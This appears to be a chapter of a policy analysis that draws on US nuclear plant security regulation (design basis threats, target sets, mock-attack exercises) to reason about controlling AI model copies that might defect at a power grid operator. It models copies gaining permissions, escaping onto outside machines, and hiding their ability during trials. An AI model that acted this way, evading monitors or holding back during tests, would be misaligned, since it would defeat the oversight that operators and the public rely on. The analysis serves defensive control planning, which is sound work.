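The NRC rejected the request in 2007 because private guards could not reasonably be expected to shoot down an airliner, which takes military weapons such as ground-based missiles. A company would also need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and debris or a stray missile could harm people nearby. The NRC left active defence to the military and the aviation agencies, which had tightened passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and put more armed marshals on flights since 2001. Companies only had to limit the damage after a crash, under orders the NRC had begun issuing in 2002. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants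 had found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The NRC considered existing measures sufficient without beamhenges.

Two citizens' groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the rule in court, as did New York State. In *Brief for Petitioners*, Nelson and Rosenbaum (2007) argued for the groups that the NRC's main reason did not address the request, because a company that may not own anti-aircraft missiles may still build a steel fence. They added that the NRC had never said beamhenges wouldn't work, and had not explained why it chose to clean up after a crash rather than prevent one.

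The NRC won in July 2009. Writing for the majority, Hall compared an airliner to a missile, because guards can fight people who drive through a gate, but a crash leaves no surviving crew to fight. On her reading, the NRC considers barriers only against threats in the DBT, so it did not have to consider beamhenges once it had excluded aircraft. She also distinguished leaving a risk to other agencies from ignoring it, and noted that aircraft are fewer than trucks and boats and much easier for the government to track.

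Her comparison explains why the NRC can't require guards to shoot at airliners. It is less convincing about the steel barriers, since companies already use passive barriers against truck bombs. Hall answered that the NRC had added the truck barriers in 1994 as a matter of prudence, beyond the legal minimum, and so had not committed itself to doing the same for aircraft. This answer was enough to settle the case, but it doesn't show that a plant is safe without the shield.

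Judge Thomas accepted the test of what private guards can be expected to do, but dissented on aircraft. The NRC's reassuring studies were not public, and he found that the studies in the record all contradicted them. One warned that even a light aircraft hitting a control building could cause a core meltdown. The majority applied a narrow standard of review and considered only whether the NRC's conclusion was plausible. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the NRC had the legal power to draw the boundary where it did, but much weaker evidence that it drew the boundary in the right place.

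By then the NRC had dealt with aircraft separately, through a rule on reactor design. In October 2007 it proposed that designers of new types of reactor should assess the impact of a large airliner. Its staff later recommended extending the requirement to all new reactors, including those with designs the NRC had already approved. The commissioners agreed by three votes to one in February 2009, and the rule was published in June. After a crash, and with less reliance on action by the plant's staff, the reactor core must stay cooled or the containment must stay intact, and the spent fuel must stay cooled or its pool must stay intact. Westinghouse had already proposed lining the concrete shield building of its AP1000 reactor with steel plates.

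The NRC still classed an airliner attack as beyond the design basis and left the federal government to prevent it. It described the features it required in new plants as a margin of safety far above the legal minimum, and did not require existing plants to add them. So a regulator can leave an attack out of a threat specification and still make designers prepare for it. This is easiest before construction, when a wall can be made thicker by changing a drawing.

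### Whether the budget set the threat

The law limits what the NRC may consider when it draws the boundary. Companies must provide "adequate protection" of the public, and a 1987 court decision barred the agency from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. It may consider cost only when it requires more than adequate protection. The NRC said it had not used cost to set the 2007 threat, although relative costs might affect the secret guidance on how companies should defend against it.

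Nelson and Rosenbaum did not believe this. The legal limits on guards' weapons might explain why the DBT leaves out aircraft, but they do not explain why it stops at a certain number of attackers. A company can always hire more guards, and the lawyers thought expense was the only sensible reason for not requiring it. They also objected that the NRC had consulted the industry before the public rulemaking began and had left what was said out of the record.

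The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined the consultations in March 2006. It found the NRC's process for revising the threat generally logical, and the number of attackers broadly matched what the agency's threat assessment staff had first recommended. But the staff had changed some other recommendations, including some on weapons, after the industry objected. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO found that the process made it look as if the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat, but it did not conclude that the industry had dictated them. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's views and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding what a private force can reasonably be expected to defeat.

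Hall found no basis in the record for the claim about cost. She suggested that the size of a guard force might have practical limits, such as the facilities needed for a private "standing army". That is possible, but such limits are hard to separate from financial ones, because a company could build the barracks if it were willing to pay. The public record isn't enough to determine whether cost influenced the number.

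The boundary can also stay in place because there is no majority to move it. In January 2009 the NRC's staff proposed adding capabilities to the secret part of the DBT. With one of the five seats vacant, the commissioners split two to two and the proposal failed, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Critics complained that the DBT still left out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades.

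For AI, GAO's advice suggests separating the people who assess a model's abilities from those who negotiate with its operators, and writing down the assessed threat before anyone discusses what is affordable. If the operator then persuades the regulator to specify less, the size of the reduction will be on record.

### The boundary around an AI system

AI developers already draw boundaries of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models to exclude sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It rewrote the policy containing this standard in February 2026, so it may now draw the boundary elsewhere.

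The company chose the boundary itself, without a public rulemaking or a court case. It did publish the exclusions, so outsiders can see the gap more clearly than they can see the number of attackers in the NRC's DBT. But publishing an exclusion doesn't make anyone responsible for covering it. The NRC could at least point to the air force when it left out airliners. A developer that leaves out the most capable states can hope its government's intelligence services will help, but that is much weaker than having a plan both sides have rehearsed.

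Leaving sophisticated insiders out of an AI threat statement would be a serious mistake, because a capable model with wide access is a sophisticated insider. An operator that copied this exclusion would leave out the adversary the statement is meant to describe.

The test of what a private force can be expected to defeat also gives a different result for AI. A nuclear plant is not allowed to own the weapons that would stop an airliner. An AI operator already has the most effective means of stopping a defecting system on its own computers, because it can withdraw the system's credentials or switch it off. It may not notice the defection in time, but no law prevents it from trying to stop the system. If copies of the model start running on another company's machines, however, the operator generally may not break into those machines to stop them. It then needs help from the owner, the cloud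 provider or the police, much as a nuclear plant needs the air force.

The Hugging Face incident crossed this line. OpenAI was running the agents, but Hugging Face, which had not agreed to the test, had to lock some of them out of its systems. A specification that covered only damage inside the operator's network would therefore be too narrow. The operator should also have to keep its AI systems from escaping, and outside responders should be responsible only for copies that escape despite those precautions.

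If an operator can't defend against a model, the specification should restrict the deployment before it reduces the operator's duty to defend. The operator may object that nobody can reasonably be expected to defeat a model that is much better than its staff at hiding flaws in software. The NRC accepted a similar argument about airliners, but an AI operator that can't defend against 30 copies with switching rights can take those rights away.

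AI companies might reply, as the AEC did about reactors, that such a demand would stifle a useful technology. But the grid operator would lose only the copies' power to issue commands, and could keep their forecasts and reports. The stronger objection is that withdrawing the copies becomes harder with time. Once a control room has cut its staff to twelve people because copies do the rest of the work, taking the copies away could endanger the power supply. Before it depends on the model, the operator has to decide what it could manage without.

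For the harder cases, a regulator could follow the 2009 aircraft rule by leaving a very capable adversary out of the threat statement but still requiring new control systems to limit the damage it could do. The rule's preference for designs that rely less on staff is especially relevant because the twelve people on shift can't review 180 switching commands a minute. Circuit breakers that accept only a few remote commands at a time would work however clever the adversary was, as long as it couldn't change that limit.

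### Who stands behind the operator

When an attack exceeds a nuclear plant's DBT, the plant can call on organisations that the attackers probably don't control. The NRC excluded police and National Guard troops from the insider threat partly because each organisation screens its own people. Finding one corrupt police officer is little evidence that soldiers in another service are disloyal.

The same reasoning may not hold for AI. The armed forces already use commercial models, police forces may use the same ones to sort emergency calls, and cloud providers may use them to watch for intruders. If they all use the same developer's model, they have all relied on the same screening. A defect that the developer missed would be in the grid operator's copies and in the copies of everyone the operator might call for help.

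A short calculation shows the effect. Let q be the probability that the operator fails to contain a defection, and r the probability that an outside responder also fails when its own systems are working properly. Let c be the probability that the responder's copies defect too, and assume that the responder always fails when they do. The probability that nobody contains the defection is

q × (c + (1 − c) × r)

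If q and r are both 0.1 (invented figures) and the responder doesn't use the model, the result is 0.01. If the responder uses the same model and c is 0.5, the result is 0.055, more than five times as high. If c is 1, the responder adds no protection and the result is 0.1. A second police force or cloud provider that used the same model would help little, because a second copy is a poor safeguard against the first.

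The responder can keep using the model, but it needs a way to do its most important work without the model, such as staff who can disconnect a customer's machines by hand or monitoring software from an unrelated supplier. The NRC tested a similar division of work in March 2006, when it held a tabletop exercise with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI on who would do what in an aircraft attack on a plant. An exercise for AI should include the developer and the cloud provider, and should assume that nobody can trust their copies of the model.

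The drafter can prepare for this by attaching a list of what the threat statement leaves out. For the grid operator, the list might begin as follows.

| Left out of the statement | Who would have to act | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running on computers the operator doesn't own | The owner, the cloud provider and the police | They may rely on the same model to find the copies |
| The same model defecting at several grid operators at once | The developer and the government | Withdrawing the model everywhere would also disrupt organisations that depend on it |
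| Two or more employees helping the adversary | The police | They may hear of it only after the damage |
| Skill far beyond the eight-hour tasks in the statement | Nobody | The operator's staff may not recognise the attack |

The second column should list only organisations that have agreed to be included. The operator can ask the cloud provider to commit to its part in a contract, but it can't compel the police or the government, and a single company has little influence over a large developer. The second row is therefore the regulator's responsibility, since the regulator can see how many grid operators use the same model and could limit that number. The operator can deal with the last row itself by restricting what the copies may do until even a much more skilful model could not black out the region.

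## Stating the outcome to prevent and the confidence required

The grid operator's threat statement describes its adversary in 14 clauses, but its engineers couldn't work out from them how much protection to buy. Suppose the switching copies defect and cut the power to a single street before staff stop them. The protection has failed if the operator's aim was to prevent any unauthorised switching command, but it has worked if the aim was to prevent a wide blackout.

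The engineers also need to know how confident they must be that the defence will work. A defence that stops nine defections in ten might cost a small fraction of one that stops 999 in a thousand, and the threat statement gives no basis for choosing between them. A specification therefore has to state the adversary, the outcome to prevent and the confidence required.

US rules for power reactors state the outcome to prevent and the confidence required in 10 CFR 73.55, separately from the adversary, which is defined in 10 CFR 73.1. In the proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) would change the outcome and the wording on confidence but keep the same adversary, which makes the proposal a good case for seeing how far protection can change without a change in the adversary.

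### Target sets

Nuclear planners use target sets to work out which equipment guards must protect to prevent an outcome. Each set is a minimal combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would produce that outcome, so attackers must disable or prevent every element of a set to succeed.

Take an invented reactor with two cooling pumps, A and B, either of which can keep the core cool. Both run on electricity from the grid or, if the grid fails, from a diesel generator. If both pumps stop, an operator can open a valve that lets water run down from a tank. The core melts only if

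(the valve stays shut) AND [(A AND B are lost) OR (the grid AND the diesel are lost)]

This gives two target sets. One is pump A, pump B and the valve, and the other is the grid, the diesel and the valve. Guards only need to save one item in each set, so they could defend the valve, which is in both, or one pump and the diesel.

The planner then has to allow for elements that nobody at the plant can protect. NEI Magazine points out that attackers can easily cut the power supply from outside, so the planner should assume that the grid is lost. The attackers then have only the diesel and the valve left to disable. NEI Magazine also claims that some real plants keep supposedly independent safety systems so close together that attackers could disable a whole target set from one location.

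The outcome to prevent determines which items belong in a set. If that outcome is a large release of radiation rather than a melted core, the attackers must also break open the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor, so each set gains an element. (This assumes that the melted core doesn't break the containment from inside.) If the attackers can't carry enough explosive to breach the concrete, they can't complete either set, and the same reactor needs far fewer guards against the same attackers.

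### A new outcome for the same adversary

A nuclear power plant must currently prevent significant core damage and sabotage of its spent fuel. An older Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice gives draining the spent fuel pool as an example of such sabotage, because the uncovered fuel would heat up and could release radioactive material.

Under the proposal, a plant would have to prevent any release, whatever its source, that would expose people to more than certain radiation doses. The doses come from existing rules on reactor design. One rule sets 25 rem for a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area during any two hours after the release begins. The same figure applies to a person further out, at the edge of a zone with few residents, for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. Twenty-five rem is about 40 times what an average American receives in a year from all sources.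 The rule states that the figure is a reference value for judging plant designs and doesn't imply that such a dose is acceptable for the public in an emergency.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the difference between the two outcomes. About half of the core melted, but the containment held, and the NRC has estimated that people at the site boundary received less than 0.1 rem. If saboteurs had caused the same damage, the plant's protection would have counted as a failure under the current rule and a success under the proposed one.

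The NRC's main reason for the change is that some new reactor designs don't have a conventional core, so the term "core damage" may not apply to them. Existing water-cooled plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The agency also asked commenters whether the change would help future plants, because an alternative section for new reactors already offers a flexible objective.

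The proposal would also move the definition of a target set from guidance into the rule and tie it to the new doses. It would let owners of some separate spent fuel stores choose requirements that don't include the DBT, so fewer sites might have to prepare for the adversary even though its description stays the same.

### High assurance and reasonable assurance

The NRC's current security rules require "high assurance" of protection. The proposal would replace this in six sections with "reasonable assurance", the term the agency uses for reactor safety. The NRC's commissioners decided in October 2016 that the two terms are equivalent, and also said that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

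If that is right, the new wording changes nothing. But a company disputing an inspector's finding would probably rather argue about "reasonable" than about "high". The NRC has given neither term a probability, so an outsider can't measure whether the standard has changed.

Numbers would be hard to use at a nuclear plant. Suppose a rule required each plant to defeat the DBT adversary in at least 95 percent of attacks. A plant that could just manage this would win n independent exercises in a row with probability

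0.95ⁿ

which first drops below 5 percent when n is 59. A plant would therefore need 59 straight wins to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it met the standard. At one full exercise a year, that would take 59 years.

However, a requirement stated without numbers can hide poor performance. Mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 nuclear plants tested by 1998, when the rules already required high assurance, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

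An AI operator could run 59 simulated defections in a day, so its specification can state the required confidence as a number. The results would overstate how well the safeguards work if the model recognised the trials and held back.

### Achievable target sets and three routes

The proposal's largest change concerns plants whose attackers can't reach the outcome. A plant that chose the new approach would list its target sets and then work out which ones are "achievable". An achievable set meets three conditions:

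- The DBT adversary is capable of destroying or disabling everything in it.
- Nobody could repair the situation between the end of the attackers' interference and a release above the set doses.
- Once the set is lost, the release is irreversible.

In this analysis, the plant may not assume that its guards will defeat the attackers, but it may count the time they give operators to act. It may count an operator's action only if there is enough time, the attackers can't interfere, the equipment is ready, and trained staff have a written procedure. The plant must also consider cyber attacks.

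What follows depends on whether the plant relies on active measures, such as operators' actions, detection systems or armed guards. In the invented reactor, the containment wall is a passive measure and the operator opening the valve is an active one.

| What the plant shows | What it must do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target set, without counting any active measures | Nothing further under 10 CFR 73.55 |
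| No achievable target set, counting active measures | Keep security plans, which may be limited to making sure those measures work against the DBT |
| At least one achievable target set | Meet the full requirements |

The exemption in the top row is broad because section 73.55 contains the NRC's requirements for armed responders, mock attacks and a programme against insiders. An exempt plant would still have to follow rules on cyber security, drug testing and sensitive information. The notice is inconsistent about background checks. One list keeps the full programme, while the proposed legal text replaces it with a lighter one without psychological assessments.

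The NRC expects mainly new designs with built-in security features to use the alternatives. It would also require applicants for new reactors to consider safety and security together during design, which makes sense if a thick enough wall can save a company the cost of a guard force. Existing plants that already comply wouldn't have to change anything.

### Savings, reasons and objections

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how much it discounts future savings. About 99 percent of the savings would go to the industry. If the fifty or so power plant sites received all of that, each would save roughly $1 million a year. The estimate doesn't separate out the savings from weaker or simpler security, and the proposal also covers drug testing, work hours and secret documents. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security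 regulation changes* (2026) describes the proposal as an "omnibus" of loosely related changes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal carries out a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh says the old rules reflect past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would remove burdens "without compromising security".

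Lyman disagrees, arguing in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the clear objective is to save reactor owners money. He objects that the new outcome would tolerate sabotage that causes a larger release than Three Mile Island did. He is right about the size of the release, since 25 rem is at least 250 times the highest dose the NRC estimated at the boundary in 1979. Whether that is acceptable is a political question. The NRC's summary of its cost analysis gives an estimate of the savings but not of any change in the chance that an attack succeeds.

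He also objects that a plant could dismiss its armed responders and rely on the local police, who have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. The proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders, but a plant that relied wholly on outside forces would need the Commission's approval. The plant would also have to be able to delay attackers until those forces arrived, and have a plan in case they couldn't. These conditions address his concern about late arrival better than his concern about training, because the qualification rules for guards wouldn't apply to the police.

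The group did welcome stricter protection against theft of a more highly enriched fuel that many small experimental reactors need. The outcome to prevent here is theft, and the NRC judged that the existing rules from 1979 did too little to prevent it.

The proposal isn't yet law. Public comments closed on 27 July 2026, and the final rule is due on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September. As of February, the NRC planned to publish it in November 2026. Plants would have 180 days after publication to comply, so even on the current schedule the old requirements would apply until about July 2027.

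### Safety by limited permissions

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman find risky permissions by working backwards from a model's wrong answers on a test. An operator can also work backwards from the outcome, as nuclear planners do. The operator lists every minimal combination of permissions that would be enough to cause the outcome, then checks whether its AI systems collectively hold all the permissions in any one combination. Because the copies may defect together, it has to consider the combined permissions of all 300.

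If no combination is complete, the operator is in the same position as the plant in the top row. The argument depends on few assumptions about skill, because even a highly skilled model can't open a circuit breaker without some means of doing so. Clauses 5, 6, 8 and 11 of the threat statement, on speed, extra copies, skill and patience, would no longer affect the result.

The grid operator fails this test. A wide blackout takes five insiders with switching rights, and 30 copies have those rights, so 142,506 different groups of five copies could cause one. Cutting the number of switching copies to four would not be enough, because clause 9 gives the adversary one employee's credentials and clause 10 gives it another employee's help. If both employees have switching rights, they and three copies make five. The operator could therefore keep at most two switching copies. Together, these would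 issue up to 12 commands a minute, which the 12 people on shift could check if they did nothing else.

Even two may be too many, because copies can use the permissions they have to gain others. The 90 software copies have no switching rights, but one of them might be able to edit the program that sends the commands. To find such routes, the operator lists everything the copies are authorised to do, adds whatever they could obtain by doing it, and repeats this until the list stops growing. For example, a copy that maintains the forecasting software could read a password stored on the same server. The password might open a maintenance account, and if that account could grant switching rights, the three permissions would together form a target set, although each looked harmless on its own.

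The number of these steps a model could complete still depends on its skill. For a strong model, the cautious assumption is that it can get past any software-only barrier. The operator would then count only barriers that only someone on site can remove, such as a limit inside each circuit breaker that technicians can change only at the substation.

Permissions can also combine through people. The 160 copies that write forecasts can't switch anything, but if staff act on the forecasts without checking them, a false one could lead them to shut down the wrong power station. If the operator replies that its staff would notice, it is relying on an active measure and has to show that the measure works against an adversary that can mislead them.

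| Arrangement | Can the copies cause a wide blackout? | What the operator relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies can switch | Yes | All its defences |
| Two copies can switch, but software copies can reach the control system | Yes, by granting themselves more rights | All its defences |
| No copies can switch, and staff approve all software changes | Only if staff miss a harmful change or act on a false report | The staff's checks |
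| No copies can switch, and fixed limits in the breakers prevent a wide blackout whatever commands arrive | No | The limits, and the accuracy of the engineers' analysis |

An operator that reaches the bottom row has shown only that its copies can't cause a wide blackout. They could still corrupt the fault log or leak the network diagrams to someone planning a physical attack. A single copy with permission to read the diagrams and send messages outside is a complete target set for a leak. The operator should therefore list every outcome it considers unacceptable and repeat the analysis for each.

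An AI operator should also keep monitoring the copies after it passes the analysis. Someone may overlook a stored password, or a department may grant a new permission, and only monitoring or a fresh analysis would reveal the mistake. The operator would save much less by switching off its logs than an exempt nuclear plant would save in guards' wages.

With the analysis done, the grid operator could add a page to its threat statement with two requirements:

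1. The operator must prevent any loss of supply to more than 100,000 customers that lasts longer than an hour.
2. Wherever this depends on staff or monitoring software, those measures must stop the adversary in at least 95 of every 100 attempts, and the operator must show this by trials.

Both figures are invented. The regulator should set the real ones, because a company could otherwise meet any standard by choosing an outcome that its AI systems can't reach.

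### Thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that state which model abilities would require stronger safeguards, and some define outcomes quite precisely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition is about as definite as the NRC's dose values, but it covers only catastrophes and would not count a regional blackout that killed a few dozen people.

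The frameworks are much vaguer about confidence. OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, a model reached one threshold when its reasoning and stealth meant that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out that it would undermine human control. The threshold was cautious, because doubt alone triggered it, but it didn't specify how sure the company had to be once the safeguards were in place. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the policy asked for an argument, above a certain level of ability, that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to "acceptable levels".

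Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to this kind of language in *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that Cold War risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems, established levels of risk that society accepted and that engineers still use to judge dangerous technology. Nobody has made a comparable public decision for AI, so companies and AI safety groups have set their own levels. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They are mainly concerned with military use of AI, where they think competition raises the accepted level of risk.

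The criticism is fair for phrases such as "acceptable levels", but AI companies aren't alone in using undefined terms. The nuclear term "reasonable assurance" isn't defined by a number either. But when a nuclear company claims reasonable assurance, an inspector can ask for its target sets, check which active measures it has counted, and watch its guards face a mock attack. A developer that borrows the term should likewise be able to show an outside reviewer the outcomes it has ruled out, the combinations of permissions that would produce them, and the evidence that its AI systems can't assemble any of those combinations.

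## Designing and testing against the specified adversary

Once a nuclear plant's security managers know which adversary to defend against and which outcome to prevent, they have to decide where to put the fences, alarms and guards. GAO auditors visited four plants after the NRC strengthened the DBT in 2003. All four had spent their money on detecting attackers early, delaying them, and getting armed guards into position to stop them.

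### Detection, delay and response

To detect attackers sooner, the plants added cameras and random patrols on their outlying land, which contains nothing worth sabotaging. To delay attackers, the plants put fences around the reactor buildings, blocked off entrances and installed more obstacles inside. To strengthen their response, they built bullet-resistant posts, put more guards on each shift and gave guards more training.

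The plants differed in where they planned to stop an attack. One had a lot of open ground and installed a second intrusion alarm far from the reactor. Another posted guards at "choke points" inside, which attackers would have to pass on the way to their targets. This also avoided posting guards on a side of the site where they might have received higher radiation doses.

Each attribute in the DBT affects a particular part of the design. The attackers' tools and explosives determine how long a door holds. Attackers who know the site can choose the route with the fewest alarms, and if they have inside help, an alarm may never sound. Their numbers and weapons affect whether the guards can defeat them.

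The size of the truck bomb in the design basis threat determines how far from the reactor a plant must stop vehicles. When the NRC increased that size, plants added a second ring of barriers farther out, made of concrete blocks or, at one plant, boulders weighing up to seven tons. Guards can do little about a truck bomb that has already reached the building, so the barrier has to be in place beforehand.

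### The time left after an alarm

Guards can interrupt an attack only if they can respond in less time than the attackers still need when they are detected. In a hypothetical example, attackers have just climbed a plant's fence and need another 240 seconds to finish.

| Attackers' next step | Duration | Time left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Run to the reactor building | 30 seconds | 240 seconds |
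| Cut through the outer door | 90 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Cut through the inner door | 80 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Place the explosives | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

The guards need 180 seconds to check an alarm and reach their positions. If the fence alarm sounds, they arrive with 60 seconds to spare. If the first alarm comes from the outer door, when the cutting starts, they arrive with 30 seconds to spare. If it comes from the inner door, they arrive a minute too late, however sensitive the alarm is.

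Suppose the fence alarm detects 80 percent of attackers, and the outer door alarm detects half of those the fence alarm misses. The probability that the guards interrupt the attack is then

1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

They still have to win the fight, which security engineers call neutralising the attackers. The effectiveness of the whole system is

P(attack stopped) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

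If guards arrive in time for 90 percent of attacks and win 85 percent of those fights, they stop 76.5 percent of attacks (0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765), so attackers succeed nearly one time in four. The next table changes only the response time.

| Response time | Alarms that come in time | P(interruption) | P(attack stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | Fence and outer door | 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 220 seconds | Fence only | 0.8 | 0.68 |
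| 250 seconds | None | 0 | 0 |

Real response times vary between attacks, so effectiveness would fall more smoothly than this. But the table shows why designers work out the timing before buying better rifles. Guards who won 95 percent of their fights would raise the result in the first row to 0.855 and leave the last row at zero. Obstacles outside the fence would add nothing either, because the attackers would get past them before any alarm sounded.

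The calculation covers only one route, so designers repeat it for the others and judge the plant by the worst route. It also assumes that the two alarms fail independently. An insider who could switch off both alarms would reduce the probability of interruption to zero.

### Twenty seconds against ten minutes

Suppose the grid operator keeps its 30 switching copies, and that 60 well-chosen commands would black out the region. The copies can issue 180 commands a minute, so they would need 20 seconds. The 12 people on shift would have to notice the unusual switching, rule out a fault or a storm, agree to cut off the copies and then do it, which takes ten minutes. Even if an alarm sounded at the first command, they would be 580 seconds late. Staff training wouldn't solve this, for the same reason that guards can't stop a truck bomb at the wall, so the limits have to be in place before the attack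 begins.

One option is to lengthen the delay. Each circuit breaker could wait 15 minutes before carrying out a remote command, which would give staff enough time to cancel it if the alarm sounded within the first five minutes. Automatic equipment that opens a breaker during a fault would still act at once, because it doesn't depend on remote commands.

In an emergency, two people in the control room could skip the wait by each turning a physical key. Under the threat statement, the adversary has one employee's credentials and one employee's help, but stolen credentials can't turn a key, and the helper could turn only one. The copies might still trick a second person into turning the other key, so staff would have to confirm the emergency in a way the copies can't falsify.

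The operator's standard requires staff and monitoring software to stop the adversary in at least 95 percent of attempts. If staff alerted in time cut off the copies correctly 98 percent of the time, the alarm must sound within five minutes in about 97 percent of attempts (0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.97).

The operator could instead respond faster, with software that suspends the copies' switching rights two seconds after detecting suspicious activity. By then the copies would have issued six commands. But the operator would have to show that the 90 software copies couldn't alter the cut-off. It would also have to tolerate false alarms, which the adversary could cause deliberately during a storm, when the operator most needs its switching copies. The 20 approving copies can't provide the alarm, because the threat statement includes them among the attackers.

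Other outcomes have different timelines and so need different defences. A copy that leaks the network diagrams needs to send only one message, so the operator has to delay outgoing messages until someone has checked them. A copy that falsifies the fault log over a year leaves plenty of time for a ten-minute response, but staff may never notice the changes, so the operator needs better detection.

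### How a mock attack works

Calculations like these depend on estimates of how well alarms and people will perform. The NRC checks a plant's performance with force-on-force exercises, in which a team playing the DBT adversary attacks the plant. Since 2005, Congress has required these exercises at least once every three years.

NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency's mock attacks on plants worked in 2025. Inspectors first spent a week at the plant, where they studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the site. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command helped the inspectors write scenarios that targeted the plant's weak points. The mock attackers then had two weeks to plan and rehearse. During that time, the plant's operator could challenge anything it considered unrealistic or beyond the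 design basis threat, according to an NRC background paper. In the second week on site, the attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a complete target set.

The participants fire blanks and laser bursts, wear sensors that register hits, and simulate explosives and the breaching of barriers. Referees, known as controllers, watch each participant. A second squad of guards protects the real plant during the exercise. The defenders know an attack will come within a period of several hours, but they don't know the scenario, according to the Congressional Research Service.

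In 2025 the NRC held and scored 33 exercises in 18 inspections and cancelled three more because of bad weather or a lapse in government funding.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set by following the approved plan | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set but lost part of it first | 1 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise, so nobody could judge the outcome | 0 |
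| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole target set | 2 |

A plant can defeat the attackers and still get an indeterminate result, for example if its guards improvise in ways that contradict their training. The NRC wants to know whether the plan works, and it learns little about that from a lucky win.

### Results before and after 2001

The NRC ran its first programme of exercises from 1991 to 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) covers all 80 reports, from 68 sites, 12 of which the NRC tested twice. In 29 of the 80 reports (36 percent), the attackers won at least one exercise.

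The mock attackers often faced stronger defenses than real ones would have. Plants had up to 12 months' notice, and some used it to train their guards further, hire more or build new barriers. The plant lost at least once in 22 percent of the 45 evaluations whose reports recorded such preparations, and in 54 percent of the other 35. The true effect of preparation is uncertain because the reports missed much of it. They recorded extra guards in 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that plants had used more guards than their security plans required in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, by an average of 80 percent. The plants could send the extra guards home afterwards, since the NRC could enforce only what was in the plan.

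The attackers were also weak. They were off-duty guards and plant managers with no training in terrorist tactics. They usually carried rubber guns, so controllers had to guess who had been hit. The NRC never tested the full DBT. The official in charge explained that too many plants would have lost, which might have ended the programme.

His fear was reasonable, because the NRC had cancelled the exercises once before, in the summer of 1998, after pressure from an industry embarrassed by the results. According to Lyman, the agency reinstated them only after the dispute reached the press and staff objected, including David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises. The NRC's commissioners complained that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced or very useful picture of the agency's role (NRC, 2003).

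By late 2005 the tests were harder. GAO's auditors watched mock attacks that used the full number of attackers in the DBT, a simulated vehicle bomb, explosives and information from an insider. At one plant, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in each of three exercises. Twice they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. In two exercises, guards left the posts covering a breach in the perimeter once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT specified. A real force with one more member could have entered through the breach. The plant's owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant passed when the NRC retested it.

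Since 2018, mock attackers have won zero to two exercises a year. Because they now have laser weapons and better training, this is fairly strong evidence that plants defend themselves better than in the 1990s. Even Lyman, a persistent critic, agrees, although he estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the plants tested still fail each year. The NRC has been lenient about the failures. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led only to "green" findings, its lowest severity grade, although each could have meant a meltdown in a real attack.

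### Advance notice and the choice of attackers

By 2006, the NRC had reduced the notice it gave plants before an exercise to between 8 and 12 weeks. The NRC can't surprise a plant completely, because the plant needs time to organise a second squad of guards and make sure nobody brings live ammunition into the exercise. But the defenders knew more than they needed to. In the exercises GAO watched, the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began. At one plant, an employee made gestures during a safety check that could have shown the guards which targets the attackers would choose.

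DOE handles advance notice of tests better. It gives its nuclear sites up to a year's warning and lets them strengthen their defences, but any improvement must become part of the site's permanent security plan, so a site that hires extra guards for the test has to keep them.

The choice of attackers caused a bigger dispute. After 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the industry to train a standing team of mock attackers drawn from the guards of many plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body, hired the security company Wackenhut to run it. According to a special inquiry at the NRC, Wackenhut already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants, so it would often be testing its own guards. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had expected the NRC to create its own team and called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest". GAO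 pointed out that Wackenhut faced accusations of cheating in earlier DOE exercises.

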